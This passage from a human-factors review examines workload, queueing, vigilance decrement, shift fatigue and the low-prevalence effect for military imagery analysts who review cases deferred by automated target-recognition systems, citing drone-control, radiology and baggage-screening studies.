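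This theorem covers one operator whose identical tasks arrive at regular intervals. It addresses whether the queue stays bounded, not how long cases wait or how many decisions are correct. In a later paper, *Dynamical Queue-based Task Management Policies for Human Operators*, Savla and Frazzoli extend the model to tasks of different sizes. They prove that variation in task size raises the maximum rate of work the operator can sustain, a result they call surprising. They also call the experimental justification for their model "loose", so the model should be tested on analysts before anyone uses it to schedule their breaks.

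### Do people get worse above 70%?

Research on drone control often cites a simpler rule, that people's performance drops significantly once they are busy more than 70% of the time. In the running example, this rule would lower the highest acceptable deferral rate from 30% to 21%. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008) cites three sources for the rule: a 1978 study by Schmidt of air traffic controllers' workload, a 1983 book by Rouse, and an experiment on missile control that Cummings had run with a colleague.

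Lee, Kolling and Lewis report in *Workload Modeling using Time Windows and Utilization in an Air Traffic Control* that Schmidt used a queueing model and found that the average delay to tasks rose rapidly as controllers went from being busy 65% of the time to 75%. The standard queueing formula gives a similar rise even if the controller works equally well throughout. For one person with two-minute tasks, the formula gives a mean wait of 3.7 minutes at 65% and six minutes at 75%. For a team of six sharing a queue, the mean wait is only 22 seconds at 70%. Schmidt's result is a good reason not to load a lone controller too heavily, but it does not show that people make more mistakes above 70%.

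The missile experiment is better evidence because it measured how people performed. In a simulation, 42 US Navy personnel monitored and redirected 8, 12 or 16 missiles, and those with 16 did significantly worse on several measures. Because the experiment tested only three numbers of missiles, it is stronger evidence that 16 was too many than that the limit is 70%. Redirecting missiles is also a different skill from identifying a vehicle in an image.

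Lee, Kolling and Lewis ran their own experiment across a range of loads. In a simplified air traffic task, 28 students set the speed of each new aircraft to avoid collisions. They worked in spells of 75 to 240 seconds, with breaks of 8 to 30 seconds between them. The researchers measured utilisation from the start of each break, so it climbed from about 33% to 90% during a spell of work.

Errors rose in a roughly straight line as utilisation increased, with no sudden change at 70%. The fitted error rate was 28% at 33% utilisation, 33% at 70%, and 36% at 90%. But higher utilisation also meant more time since the last break, so the experiment can't separate the effect of being busy from that of going without rest. The longest session was 20 minutes, and the students had no experience of air traffic control.

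The evidence therefore supports leaving analysts some slack but does not establish how much. A working limit of 70% load would at least keep queues short, but planners should not expect analysts to be accurate below it or to fail just above it.

Cummings and Mitchell examine a delay that percentage busy time misses, which occurs when people do not notice that something needs their attention. They start with a formula for how many vehicles one operator can control, NT/IT + 1, where NT is how long a vehicle can safely go without attention and IT is how long the operator takes to deal with it. If each vehicle can run for ten minutes and then needs two minutes of attention, the limit is six vehicles. Cummings and Mitchell add waiting time to IT. If each vehicle also waits three minutes for the operator to become free or to notice it, the limit falls to three.

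In a model fitted to data from people who supervised four simulated drones, accounting for waiting time lowered the predicted limit on how many drones one person can control by up to 67%. Most of the waiting came from operators losing track of the situation. Even with highly automated drones that acted unless the operator intervened, the predicted limit fell by 36%. The experiment did not test these predictions by adding drones until performance broke down.

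A queue that presents the next case automatically should avoid much of this delay, but analysts still need time to take in a new scene. If they need 15 seconds before each two-minute review, the team's capacity falls from 180 to 160 cases an hour. With 24% of cases deferred, utilisation rises to 90% and the mean wait triples to 2.8 minutes.

### Second looks at difficult images

Analysts may want to put a hard case back in the queue for later. Bertuccelli and Cummings modelled this in *Operator Choice Modeling for Collaborative UAV Visual Search Tasks* as a queue that cases can re-enter. They simulated the model, then tested it with 36 people, 30 of them aged 18 to 25. Each participant directed six simulated drones and searched the aerial images they returned for objects such as a fighter jet or a helicopter pad. A new search location appeared every 30 seconds on average. Participants could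 miss the target or pick the wrong place, but because every image contained a target, the experiment could not measure false alarms on empty images.

Each person tried three versions of the task in 20-minute sessions. In one, they had to give an answer before moving on. In another, they could put an image back, and a message suggested doing so after 25 seconds. In the third, the system automatically put the image back after 25 seconds.

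| Average per session | Must answer | May put back | Put back after 25 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that were correct | 73% | 80% | 78% |
| Search time per image | 21.8 seconds | 19.8 seconds | 18.9 seconds |
| Time spent busy | 43% | 46% | 46% |

The option to put images back made people's answers more accurate, but it did not help them find more targets. The share of possible targets they found fell from about 55% to 51%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. People who took more second looks tended to find fewer targets.

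Participants were wrong 23% of the time on their first look at an image, 42% on a second and 63% on a third. Part of this rise must be because the hard images were the ones that came back. Bertuccelli and Cummings also suspect that participants guessed to get rid of images they had seen before, since these contained no new information. Most of the benefit seems to have come from skipping hard images altogether, and participants never returned to many of those they put back.

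A military analyst might do better on a second look if the drone had flown past again in the meantime or a colleague had found earlier images. Without new images or information, returned cases mainly add to the queue. If each look in the running example had a one-in-ten chance of sending the case back, the team would face 160 looks an hour instead of 144. Utilisation would rise from 80% to 89%, and the mean wait for each look would more than double, to 2.1 minutes.

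The simulation predicted that 53% to 58% of targets would be found across the three versions, fairly close to the 51% to 54% found in the experiment. For the optional version, however, the researchers had to supply the simulation with how often participants actually returned images, so that result was only partly a prediction.

### When faster machine drafts lengthen the queue

Software can also give the analyst a draft answer to check, such as "probably a tank". Bartolucci and Vivo's model describes similar office work, in which AI produces a first draft, a person reviews it, and some errors slip through and come back as extra work. Cases take little time unless they come back, and then they take a lot. The average time per case can therefore fall while the variation grows, and the waiting time depends on both.

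In their main example, a case done by hand takes an hour on average, with little variation. With AI, the reviewer spends half an hour on every draft, and 15% of cases later need repairs that take more than two hours. The average time per case falls to 51 minutes. The table applies their formula to a team that can do one hour of work per hour, and counts repairs as part of the time spent on a case.

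| Cases an hour | Method | Mean wait | Time spent on the case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | By hand | 33 minutes | 60 minutes | 93 minutes |
| 0.5 | With AI | 42 minutes | 51 minutes | 93 minutes |
| 0.9 | By hand | 297 minutes | 60 minutes | 357 minutes |
| 0.9 | With AI | 187 minutes | 51 minutes | 238 minutes |

Below about 0.76 cases an hour, cases wait longer with AI, even though each takes less of the team's time on average. Above that rate, the team is so close to full load that the time saved affects waiting more than the variation between cases does. But in this example, when the time spent on the case itself is included, the AI method is slower only if a team working by hand would be roughly 48% to 67% busy, and then by little more than a minute. Longer repairs or a smaller time saving would increase the delay.

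AI helps an already overloaded team only if checking and repairs together take less time than doing the work by hand, and only if the AI handles enough of the cases. If work arrives 10% faster than the team in this example can do it by hand, at least 61% of cases must go through the AI to stop the queue from growing.

The model also predicts that reviewers will check less as the queue grows. A minute spent on one draft delays every case behind it, so the best policy for a busy reviewer is to let the safer-looking drafts through unchecked. The reviewer checks a draft only if its chance of containing an error is above

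θ ÷ (κK)

where θ is the cost of a unit of the reviewer's time, including the delay to other cases, κ is how quickly checking removes errors, and K is the loss from an error that gets through. A longer queue raises θ, and with it the threshold.

In one worked example, Bartolucci and Vivo make risky drafts more common while the arrival rate stays the same. Checking these drafts lengthens the queue, and the chance of error above which a draft gets checked rises from about 11% to 33%. A draft with a 30% chance of error is therefore no longer checked. For a draft with a 50% chance of error, their formula cuts the checking time from 46 minutes to 13. The reviewer in this model checks less because that is best for the whole queue, not because of fatigue or carelessness.

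Bartolucci and Vivo derived these results mathematically for a single queue, using illustrative numbers, and did not test them on reviewers. They point out that a fixed threshold is risky when someone is trying to get past it. An enemy who learned which kinds of images analysts pass without close review could disguise vehicles to produce similar images.

Military errors may also be harder to count than office errors. A faulty invoice comes back to the team that approved it, but if an analyst wrongly dismisses a missile launcher, it may drive away before anyone notices the mistake. Bartolucci and Vivo warn that AI looks cheaper than it is when its errors fall outside the work that an organisation measures.

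## How attention falls during a watch and across shifts

People who watch a display for rare events usually get worse at detecting them as the watch goes on. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. The queueing formulas do not account for it.

Research on how attention falls during a watch began in 1943, when the psychologist Norman Mackworth took on a commission to find out why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar screens. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes how he copied the work in a laboratory. Observers watched a line like a clock hand move in regular steps and reported an occasional double jump. Over a two-hour watch, their detection rate dropped steeply in the first half hour and then declined more slowly.

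Mackworth also found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on the observer's performance reduced or removed the decrement, according to *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of about 75 years of research. Urging observers to be especially attentive had no effect.

### What changes when detections fall

An analyst can find fewer targets because sensitivity has fallen, as with the tired analyst in the earlier example, or because the response criterion has become stricter, as with the cautious one. A supervisor can try to loosen a strict criterion by telling the analyst how many targets to expect or how serious a miss would be. An analyst whose sensitivity has fallen needs rest, relief or clearer imagery.

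Klein and Feltmate stress another cause, which researchers proposed in 1963 and often neglected afterwards. The observer may stop attending for a while, by dozing, looking away or thinking about something else. During a lapse the observer reports nothing, so hits and false alarms both fall.

Lapses can easily be mistaken for the other two causes. Suppose the rested analyst from the earlier example, with 80 hits and 90 false alarms in 1,000 clips, misses a random quarter of the clips entirely and flags nothing in them. That leaves 60 hits and about 68 false alarms. The formulas then give a d′ of 1.69 instead of 2.12 and a criterion of 0.59 instead of 0.22. The analyst appears to have become less sensitive and more cautious, though neither is true for the clips the analyst watched.

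Ever since researchers first measured the decline in detection during a watch, they have disagreed about its causes. In the early 1960s, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found that observers' criterion for reporting a signal grew stricter during a watch while their sensitivity, d′, held steady. Around the same time, Jane Mackworth and Taylor found that d′ fell when observers watched a steadily moving clock hand for brief pauses. It fell even when observers had to choose which of several intervals contained the pause, a method that makes the criterion irrelevant.

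Raja Parasuraman proposed in the 1970s that sensitivity (d′) falls during a watch only if events come quickly, at least one every 2.5 seconds or so, and the observer has to compare each event with a remembered standard. In one of his experiments, people listened for 45 minutes to sounds that came 15 or 30 times a minute. Some listened for a tone hidden in a burst of noise, and others for a tone slightly louder than usual, which they could recognise only by remembering the usual loudness. Hits and false alarms declined in every group, but d′ declined only among people who listened for the louder tone at the faster rate.

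A later pooled analysis by See and colleagues seemed to overturn this rule. It covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies of adults, and sensitivity fell in the great majority of them. The average effect size was 0.71, which researchers usually call medium to large.

Part of that fall may be an artefact of how researchers calculate d′. In many vigilance experiments, people raise so few false alarms that a stricter criterion can't reduce them much further. It still reduces hits, so the calculated d′ can fall even when sensitivity hasn't changed. Take an observer with a true d′ of 3 who reviews 100 non-targets in each half hour. With a fairly lax criterion, the observer catches 84% of the targets and raises two false alarms. With a stricter one, the observer catches 50% and most likely raises none. Because d′ can't be calculated from a false-alarm rate of zero, researchers often substitute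 half a false alarm. The measured d′ then drops from 3.05 to 2.58, although the true d′ is still 3.

Thomson and colleagues tested this idea by giving people more chances to respond wrongly. Participants watched a stream of words and responded to the names of four-legged animals. One group's stream also included names of creatures without four legs, which were tempting wrong answers. When the researchers counted all the words, sensitivity appeared to fall. When they compared only the targets with the tempting wrong answers, the criterion had become stricter and sensitivity had not changed. Klein and Feltmate accept that this can happen but object that Thomson and colleagues ignored much of the older evidence.

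A newer method varies how visible the targets are. An observer who has stopped looking (a lapse) misses obvious targets as well as faint ones, while one who has lost sensitivity misses mainly the faint ones. The first researchers to apply this method found lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses. Others used it to re-examine a large set of existing data and found that lapses explained the apparent loss of sensitivity. Hemmerich and colleagues likewise report that in more recent studies of this kind, only the criterion and lapses contribute reliably to the decline.

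Klein and Feltmate conclude that sensitivity can appear to fall when it has not, either because false alarms are scarce or because attention lapses. But they say it would be wrong to claim that sensitivity never falls in vigilance tasks, and they want researchers to sort the tasks into types again with methods that avoid this artefact. An analyst on a quiet feed probably raises few false alarms, so d′ is a doubtful guide to that analyst's state. A unit that wants to know why its analysts miss things would learn more by checking whether they miss obvious events as often as subtle ones.

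### Watching video for rare events

Watching a clock hand is not much like watching a street or a compound on drone video. The closest classic experiments used film of a prison. In the early 1970s, after a series of escapes, the British government put cameras around prison grounds, and the psychologists Tickner and Poulton studied how many screens a guard could watch. RAND reviewed their work when it considered whether Air Force analysts could each watch more than one feed.

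The observers, whom RAND calls only "test subjects", watched staged footage of prisoners doing ordinary jobs. Occasionally a prisoner did something suspicious, such as running or taking too much interest in an outer wall. The observers knew only some of the kinds of incident to expect, and pressed a button whenever they thought they saw one.

| Screens watched at once | Incidents detected |
|---|---|
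| 1 | all |
| 4 or 9 | 83–84% |
| 16 | 64% or less |

Observers watching one screen raised about five false alarms an hour each. With several screens, false alarms rose by 50% to 300%, depending on the person and the conditions. The observers tended to miss brief incidents and incidents on screens at the edge of the bank. RAND concluded that the Air Force was right to assign a separate person to each feed that needs watching live.

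In another part of the work, the detection rate fell from 71% in the first hour to 62% in the second. These figures presumably come from observers watching several screens, since those with one screen caught everything. Cutting the viewing time from an hour to half an hour brought no measurable improvement, whereas in Mackworth's clock test most of the loss came in the first 30 minutes. The difference may be because moving people hold attention better than a clock hand, though the experiments were not designed to compare the two.

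*Vigilance Decrements in a Sustained Attention Task* (French, Carretta and Flach, 2011) used a task closer to an analyst's work. The participants were 16 civilian and military employees at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio, none of them described as imagery analysts. Each watched two simulated camera feeds of city traffic junctions for 45 minutes and marked any of 11 suspicious behaviours. One occurred every two and a half minutes on average, amid ordinary street life, and typically stayed in view for 11 seconds.

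Targets were so rare that each 15-minute period contained only about six. Hits fell from the first period to the second and partly recovered in the third. False alarms also fell and then rose. A loss of sensitivity alone would not have reduced false alarms, so the dip looks more like the result of a stricter criterion for reporting targets or temporary lapses in attention.

The practice session may have contributed to it. Targets were three times as frequent in practice as in the real trial, so participants probably began by expecting too many. Klein and Feltmate describe an analysis of 30 published studies which suggests that observers often start this way and report fewer targets as they learn how rare these are. Part of what looks like fading attention is then a sensible adjustment, and military trainers could produce the same dip if they practise on footage full of targets. (Rarity also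 causes misses of its own, however fresh the observer is.)

French and colleagues also tried to prevent the decline. At random moments, half the participants heard a ring tone, and the other half heard a string of digits that they had to reorder. Neither interruption significantly changed hits or false alarms. In an earlier experiment by St. John and Risser, the same kinds of interruption had cut misses by about 30%, but the task was more artificial. Participants looked for a slightly enlarged truck symbol among symbols that appeared every two seconds, with three targets a minute.

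The interruptions were also timed differently. St. John and Risser interrupted participants whenever they missed a target, in place of using a sensor to detect fading attention. French and colleagues suspect that such timing is necessary. But interrupting people after every miss can also tell them that they missed something, and Mackworth had already found that feedback works. On a live feed, nobody knows when the analyst has missed a target, so a unit could not copy that schedule without another way to detect inattention. The later experiment had 16 participants, so it may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

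### Depletion and wandering attention

Depletion theories of the decrement hold that watching is hard work that uses up a limited mental resource faster than it recovers, so performance falls. Mind-wandering theories hold that watching is so dull that attention drifts to other things. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (Rann and Almor, 2025) classifies these as overload and underload theories and adds an account based on opportunity cost, in which people shift their effort to whatever seems more worthwhile.

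Much of the evidence for depletion comes from laboratory tests. Before the video task, participants in the Wright-Patterson experiment spent 12 minutes looking for the letter O among similar shapes that flashed up for 40 milliseconds each. They rated the workload at 62.5 out of 100, and their distress scores more than doubled. Depletion would also explain why sensitivity falls further when events come faster. In See and colleagues' analysis, for tasks in which people compared sights or sounds with a remembered standard, the predicted loss of sensitivity rose from almost nothing at the slowest rates to a large effect at the fastest. But for two of the four types of task they examined, a faster rate slightly reduced the loss.

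Depletion fits the video task less well. The same participants rated the workload of watching the junctions at only about 33 out of 100, and afterwards they felt less engaged but no more distressed. The partial recovery in the last 15 minutes is also hard to explain if a resource steadily runs down, unless participants sensed that the end was near and made a final effort. Mackworth's telephone call helped too, even though taking a call requires effort and hardly counts as rest. That makes sense if the problem was mind-wandering.

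The longest record of drifting attention is in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010), a thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Thirty people, about the same age as military drone operators, each supervised four simulated unmanned vehicles for four hours. The vehicles searched a map largely by themselves, and only four targets appeared, one at the start of each hour. Participants worked three to a room, with snacks, magazines and internet access, while a camera recorded what they did.

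They spent 34% of the time attending only to the task, 22% watching the screen while doing something else, such as eating or talking, and 44% not attending to the task at all. Full attention fell from the first hour to the third and then levelled off. The mission required less than 2% of their time, but they were busy for 11% because they gave themselves extra work, such as searching more and changing the vehicles' plans.

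This extra work had mixed results. Busier participants found and destroyed targets sooner, but they also interrupted the software, which then tracked targets less well. Participants who gave the task more attention tended to score better, although the link was weak enough to be due to chance. Some participants did better than people in an earlier, busier ten-minute version of the mission, and others did worse. Hart therefore concluded that low workload does not necessarily harm performance.

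The 44% figure is not an estimate for military analysts, because Hart deliberately supplied distractions and Air Force analysts watch live video as part of a supervised crew. The thesis measured inattention directly, but it had only four targets per person for measuring missed detections. It does show that people with little to do look for something else to do, either within the task or outside it.

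Rann and Almor tested three theories of why attention declines by asking 123 people to follow a moving target in a driving simulator for about 12 minutes while responding to some signals and ignoring others. Overload should do the most harm when signals come quickly, and underload when they come slowly. If people shift effort between tasks, one task should improve as the other gets worse. The timing of the decline differed between measures and between fast and slow signals, and Rann and Almor found support for all three theories, which gives little reason to choose between them. Klein and Feltmate expect that no single explanation will cover all cases and that several causes often operate at once.

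On a quiet drone feed, where the work is light and events are few, the evidence favours mind-wandering as the reason attention falls. Following a fast pursuit across a crowded town is much more like the demanding laboratory tasks. A change of activity may be enough to help the analyst on the quiet feed, but the one following the pursuit probably needs a real rest.

### Is settling a full queue a vigilance task?

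Hemmerich and colleagues propose defining vigilance as low-intensity monitoring of the environment for rare but critical events. They distinguish it from sustained attention, which demands continuous, active processing. They compare vigilance to driving on an empty motorway, and sustained attention to driving through a city at rush hour. Working through a full queue of deferred images is closer to sustained attention, because the analyst sees one case after another and each needs an answer.

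Working from a queue should also protect the analyst from the classic decrement. A deferred image stays on the screen until the analyst deals with it, whereas Mackworth's double jump was over in a moment. Broadbent concluded from the research up to 1971 that detections do not decline when the signal stays in view. An analyst whose mind wanders for 20 seconds over a still image loses only that time, because the target is still there afterwards. At two minutes a case, the images also arrive at about one forty-eighth of the rate at which Parasuraman expected sensitivity to suffer.

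There are still reasons to expect a decline. To judge a radar image, an analyst compares it with remembered vehicles, the kind of comparison that Parasuraman linked to lost sensitivity. The pace can also be much faster than two minutes a case. If the analysts using SAIP, the radar system of the 1990s, had received every mark left after the discrimination stage, each would have had 0.9 seconds per mark, well inside the range that Parasuraman considered harmful. Staying busy doesn't prevent a decline either. In the air traffic experiment by Lee, Kolling and Lewis, students made more errors as they became busier and went longer without a break.

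In a two-hour simulation, 131 psychology students supervised four drones and answered prompts that came about twice a minute. In one task, software had marked some of the tanks in a photograph as hostile, and participants had to decide whether it had marked the right ones. Friendly and hostile tanks differed only slightly in shape and in the length of the gun barrel. In an easier task, participants checked the software's count of green diamonds. The software was right 60% of the time for half the students and 87% of the time for the rest.

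On the tank task with the less reliable software, accuracy was fairly stable for 45 minutes, fell over the next hour and recovered sharply in the last 15 minutes, when participants could see that the drones were near the end of their routes. With the more reliable software, the fall was smaller and shorter. Accuracy on the counting task held up better in the second hour. After about 45 minutes, participants on both tasks let a larger share of images reach their 20- or 30-second time limit unopened.

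These results suggest that prompted checking can also get worse over time, but later than watching for rare events does, and mainly when the images are hard and the software gives little help. Images that a system defers would meet both conditions, since the software is by definition unsure of them. However, the pattern was uneven, and accuracy on some tasks also dipped as early as the second 15 minutes. Each 15-minute period contained only seven to nine images of each kind, so a few hard ones could explain some of the swings. The students were not trained analysts, and they received about one image a minute across the two tasks, so their queue was never full.

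A full queue is therefore not a vigilance task in Mackworth's sense, and planners should not apply the clock-test curve to it. An analyst's attention can still fade, but the signs are likely to be slower answers, expired cases and less careful review of hard images, rather than unnoticed events. A smooth fatigue curve in a simulation of deferral would be an assumption, because the experiments produced no single curve. A unit can check for a decline in attention by recording each analyst's review times and errors, along with the minutes since their last break.

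When the queue is empty, an analyst waiting for the next case is again watching for a rare event, although an audible alert could replace this monitoring.

### Long shifts, nights and short sleep

The vigilance decrement appears within an hour or two, and a short break can relieve it. Tiredness builds up over long shifts, nights and months, and only sleep or a change of schedule will cure it. Lack of sleep also speeds up the decrement.

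Sleep researchers often measure tiredness with a test in which people press a key as soon as a timer appears on a screen. A response that takes half a second or longer usually counts as a lapse. Klein and Feltmate report moderate to large effects after a shortened or missed night's sleep, even when the test lasts only three minutes. The test shows that tired people react slowly to an obvious signal, but it does not measure how well they would tell a missile launcher from a lorry.

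*Main Sources of Occupational Stress and Symptoms of Burnout* (Prince, Chappelle and colleagues, 2012) reports a US Air Force survey of how tired its analysts are. In 2011, 411 people who exploited intelligence at the ground stations of the Distributed Common Ground System answered the survey, as did 152 technical and support staff at the same stations and 200 other airmen on the same bases. About 30% of those invited took part. The questionnaire scored emotional exhaustion with five questions about being drained by work.

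A similar survey in 2013 covered the 70th Intelligence, Surveillance and Reconnaissance Wing, which works mainly with intercepted signals and rarely with combat imagery. *Sources and Levels of Stress among 70th Intelligence, Surveillance, and Reconnaissance Wing* (Prince, Chappelle and colleagues, 2015) reports answers from 1,822 people, an estimated 39% of those invited.

| Group | Survey | People who answered | High exhaustion |
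|---|---|---|---|
| Ground-station exploitation staff | 2011 | 411 | 24–27% |
| Ground-station support staff | 2011 | 152 | 10–11% |
| Other airmen on the same bases | 2011 | 200 | 8% |
| 70th Wing intelligence operators | 2013 | about 1,200 | 16% |
| 70th Wing support staff | 2013 | about 600 | 10% |

(The ranges appear because the 2011 survey gives slightly different figures in its text and in its summary table.)

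Ground-station analysts named short staffing and long hours, such as weeks of 50 hours or more, among their main sources of stress. Those long weeks help explain RAND's staffing figures, which required an average of 39 hours a week over the year. A 40-hour week would leave almost no time for leave, illness or training, but someone working 50-hour weeks would complete the year's required hours in about 41 weeks, leaving 11 weeks free.

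Among the 2011 analysts, those on evening or night shifts had about twice the odds of high exhaustion of those who worked only days. People who worked 50 hours or more a week also had about twice the odds of those who worked less. (Doubling the odds less than doubles the risk. For example, it raises a 20% chance to 33%.) People who slept four hours or less before work had about five times the odds of those who slept longer, with a margin of error from two to eleven times. In the 70th Wing, people who had spent more than two years in their unit were also more likely to report high exhaustion.

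These findings do not prove that schedules cause exhaustion. Exhaustion may itself cause poor sleep, and night workers may differ from day workers in other ways. Analysts who saw more combat on their screens also reported more exhaustion, and some of them may also have worked the longest hours. The response rates were 30% and 39%, so the people who answered may have been more strained than their colleagues, or may have had more time to answer.

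The surveys measured strain but not how often analysts missed targets. Nobody compared the answers with what the analysts detected on shift, which would have been difficult because the questionnaires were anonymous. Only about 6% of the ground-station analysts had a low opinion of their own effectiveness, so most of the exhausted ones still believed that they did the job well. They may have been right, but confirming it would require a record of the targets they detected and missed.

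### Breaks and rotation

Even very short breaks can help. In an experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people watched a clock-like dial and also pressed a button whenever a light flashed. Those who worked without interruption detected fewer signals and reacted more slowly as time went on. A 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced both effects. On a live feed, someone else would have to watch during those 30 seconds.

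Crews like those RAND described usually had two imagery analysts assigned to each screen, who could have taken turns watching without more staff. The evidence suggests swapping every 30 to 60 minutes. The performance of Mackworth's observers fell most in the first half hour, while Tickner and Poulton found that observers did as well in one-hour watches as in half-hour ones. In a later survey that RAND cites, trained camera operators in 20 British town centres considered 30 to 90 minutes a desirable time to watch, although this was a preference and not a measure of their accuracy.

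Crew changes between shifts are too infrequent to prevent a vigilance decrement. French and colleagues note that drone crews typically changed every eight hours, long after the decrement would have set in. But each change of analyst also disrupts the work, because the newcomer has to learn which vehicle matters and what the ground unit has asked for. A change during a pursuit could do more harm than leaving a tired analyst in place. None of the experiments measured this disruption, so it makes sense to swap at a quiet moment near the planned time rather than exactly on the hour.

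Breaks are harder to accommodate when a team works on a queue. If each of the six analysts in the running example takes ten minutes off every hour, in turn, one of them is always away. The team's capacity falls from 180 cases an hour to 150, utilisation rises from 80% to 96%, and the mean wait grows from 0.9 minutes to nine. Lowering the deferral rate from 24% to 20% would cut the wait to about 1.1 minutes. Rested analysts may also work faster, which would recover some of the lost capacity.

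Short breaks will not cure exhaustion from lost sleep and long weeks. To address it, the 2012 report by Prince and colleagues recommends steadier shift patterns and better cycles of work and rest. It also advises commanders to fill existing vacancies before expanding operations, so that analysts don't have to work more than 50 hours a week. To follow this advice, the Air Force would need more people for each post or would have to give its analysts fewer feeds and deferred cases.

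## Why reviewers miss targets that are rarely present

People miss a larger share of targets when few of the images they see contain one. This prevalence effect occurs even when people are rested and can look at each image for as long as they like. A deferred image stays on the screen until the analyst deals with it, which should protect against the vigilance decrement but does not protect against the prevalence effect.

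A long run of images without targets is enough to produce the prevalence effect. It does not depend on time on watch, as the vigilance decrement does, or on false alerts, as alert fatigue does.

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search for targets in pictures somewhat like airport X-rays. The observers missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when one picture in a hundred did. Other researchers have since found this effect with letters, road hazards, moving displays and medical images, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

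### Hasty keypresses

Some of those misses may have been hasty key presses. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected that observers often noticed the target just after pressing the key for "absent". They asked 20 young adults from a university community to look for a tool among toys, birds, clothes and fruit. Half could press another key to reverse their previous answer.

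| Pictures with a target | Missed, no correction key | Missed, with key, before corrections | Missed, with key, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

Fleck and Mitroff gave ten people a key to correct their errors, and the group's miss rate still rose from 4% to 10% when targets were rare. They concluded that prevalence does not affect errors when people can correct them, which is a stronger claim than this result supports. Chen and Howe (2016) explain in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that later studies of harder searches found a prevalence effect even with a correction key.

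The observers took less than three seconds per image on average. An analyst who spends two minutes on an image is unlikely to make many slips of this kind, but one who has to decide every few seconds might. A button that reopens the previous image would be a simple precaution.

### A stricter criterion and an earlier stop

In the leading explanation, proposed by Wolfe and Van Wert, two thresholds shift as targets become rarer. People demand more evidence before calling an object a target, and they give up sooner on an image in which they have found nothing.

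The evidence for a stricter response criterion is extensive. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. The criterion was 1.8 standard deviations stricter at low prevalence, a very large shift, while sensitivity did not change reliably. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest shifts and the researchers could obtain data for fewer than half of the eligible comparisons.

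Observers' criterion for answering "present" also loosens when targets are very common. *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (Schneier, 2010) quotes the summary of a simulated baggage search in which 98% of the bags contained a target. Observers raised more false alarms but did not answer "present" any faster, so haste alone cannot explain how prevalence changes people's answers.

Eye tracking supports the idea that people stop searching early when targets are rare, at least with still images. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* found that searchers look at fewer objects per image when targets are rare. Live video has no next image to move on to, and *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* rejects early quitting as the explanation for why people miss rare targets in moving displays.

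Demanding more evidence for a rare target is often sensible. If p is the prevalence, an observer who wants to keep the total cost of errors low should say "target" only when the evidence is at least

(1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

times as likely to come from a target as from a non-target. If both errors cost the same, this ratio is 1 when half the images contain a target and 99 when 1% do. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false alarm, the ratio at 1% prevalence falls back to 1. A strict criterion is therefore a mistake only when misses are much more costly than false alarms, as they may be with missile launchers.

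Feedback makes the shift larger. Caruso and colleagues found a stricter criterion when observers learned after every image whether they had been right, since most of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. In some recent tasks, such as spotting road hazards, the effect appeared only with feedback. Analysts rarely get such prompt feedback, so laboratory results may exaggerate their problem. On the other hand, Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback, and their observers without a correction key still missed 31% of the rarest targets. (They had told the observers beforehand how rare the targets would be.)

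A newer account links the prevalence effect more closely to the vigilance decrement. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 members of the public search for a letter T among Ls and regularly asked whether their minds had been on the task. People reported more mind-wandering when targets were rare, at least on images that contained a target, and missed more targets when their minds wandered. In most analyses, prevalence added little to the predictions once mind-wandering was included.

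Dewis and colleagues do not attribute the whole effect to mind-wandering, and their response times support that caution. People gave "absent" answers more slowly when their minds wandered but faster when targets were rare, so mind-wandering can't explain why they stop searching early. Participants may also have sensed some of their misses, as Fleck and Mitroff's participants did, and then blamed them on mind-wandering.

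### Radiologists, screeners and analysts

The best evidence from professionals at work comes from breast screening. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 100 test mammograms, half of them with cancer, to the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Cancer remained rare, at about 1% of the cases they read. Six of the radiologists later read all 100 test mammograms in one sitting, so half the cases in that session had cancer.

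The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the later session. All six readers found seven of the 15 cancers that were missed in the clinic. But the settings differed in more than prevalence. The readers knew that the later session was an experiment, although Evans and colleagues think that real patients should, if anything, have made the radiologists more careful in the clinic. The three hours set aside for the later session may also have been quieter than a working day.

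A stricter criterion explains only part of the increase in misses, from 12% in the session to 30% in the clinic. False alarms fell from 27% to 20%, a difference that could be due to chance. Under the usual bell-curve model, a change of criterion that produced this fall would have raised misses only to about 17%. The remaining increase suggests that the radiologists also searched less thoroughly or lost concentration in the clinic.

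Other medical results are less clear. A 2003 laboratory study by Gur and colleagues found that prevalence had no significant effect on readers' overall accuracy, though a reanalysis found changes in their confidence that were consistent with a shift in criterion. In another search for lesions, neither radiologists nor novices missed more of the rarer ones. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* suggests that this may be because the task was fairly easy.

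Airport screeners also miss more targets when targets are rare. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a test in which screeners examined five sets of X-rayed bags. Banned objects were rare in every set except the fourth. The screeners were better at detecting them in that set, and the improvement carried over to the fifth. Across the studies that Caruso and colleagues pooled, professionals' criteria for reporting a target shifted about as much as novices' did.

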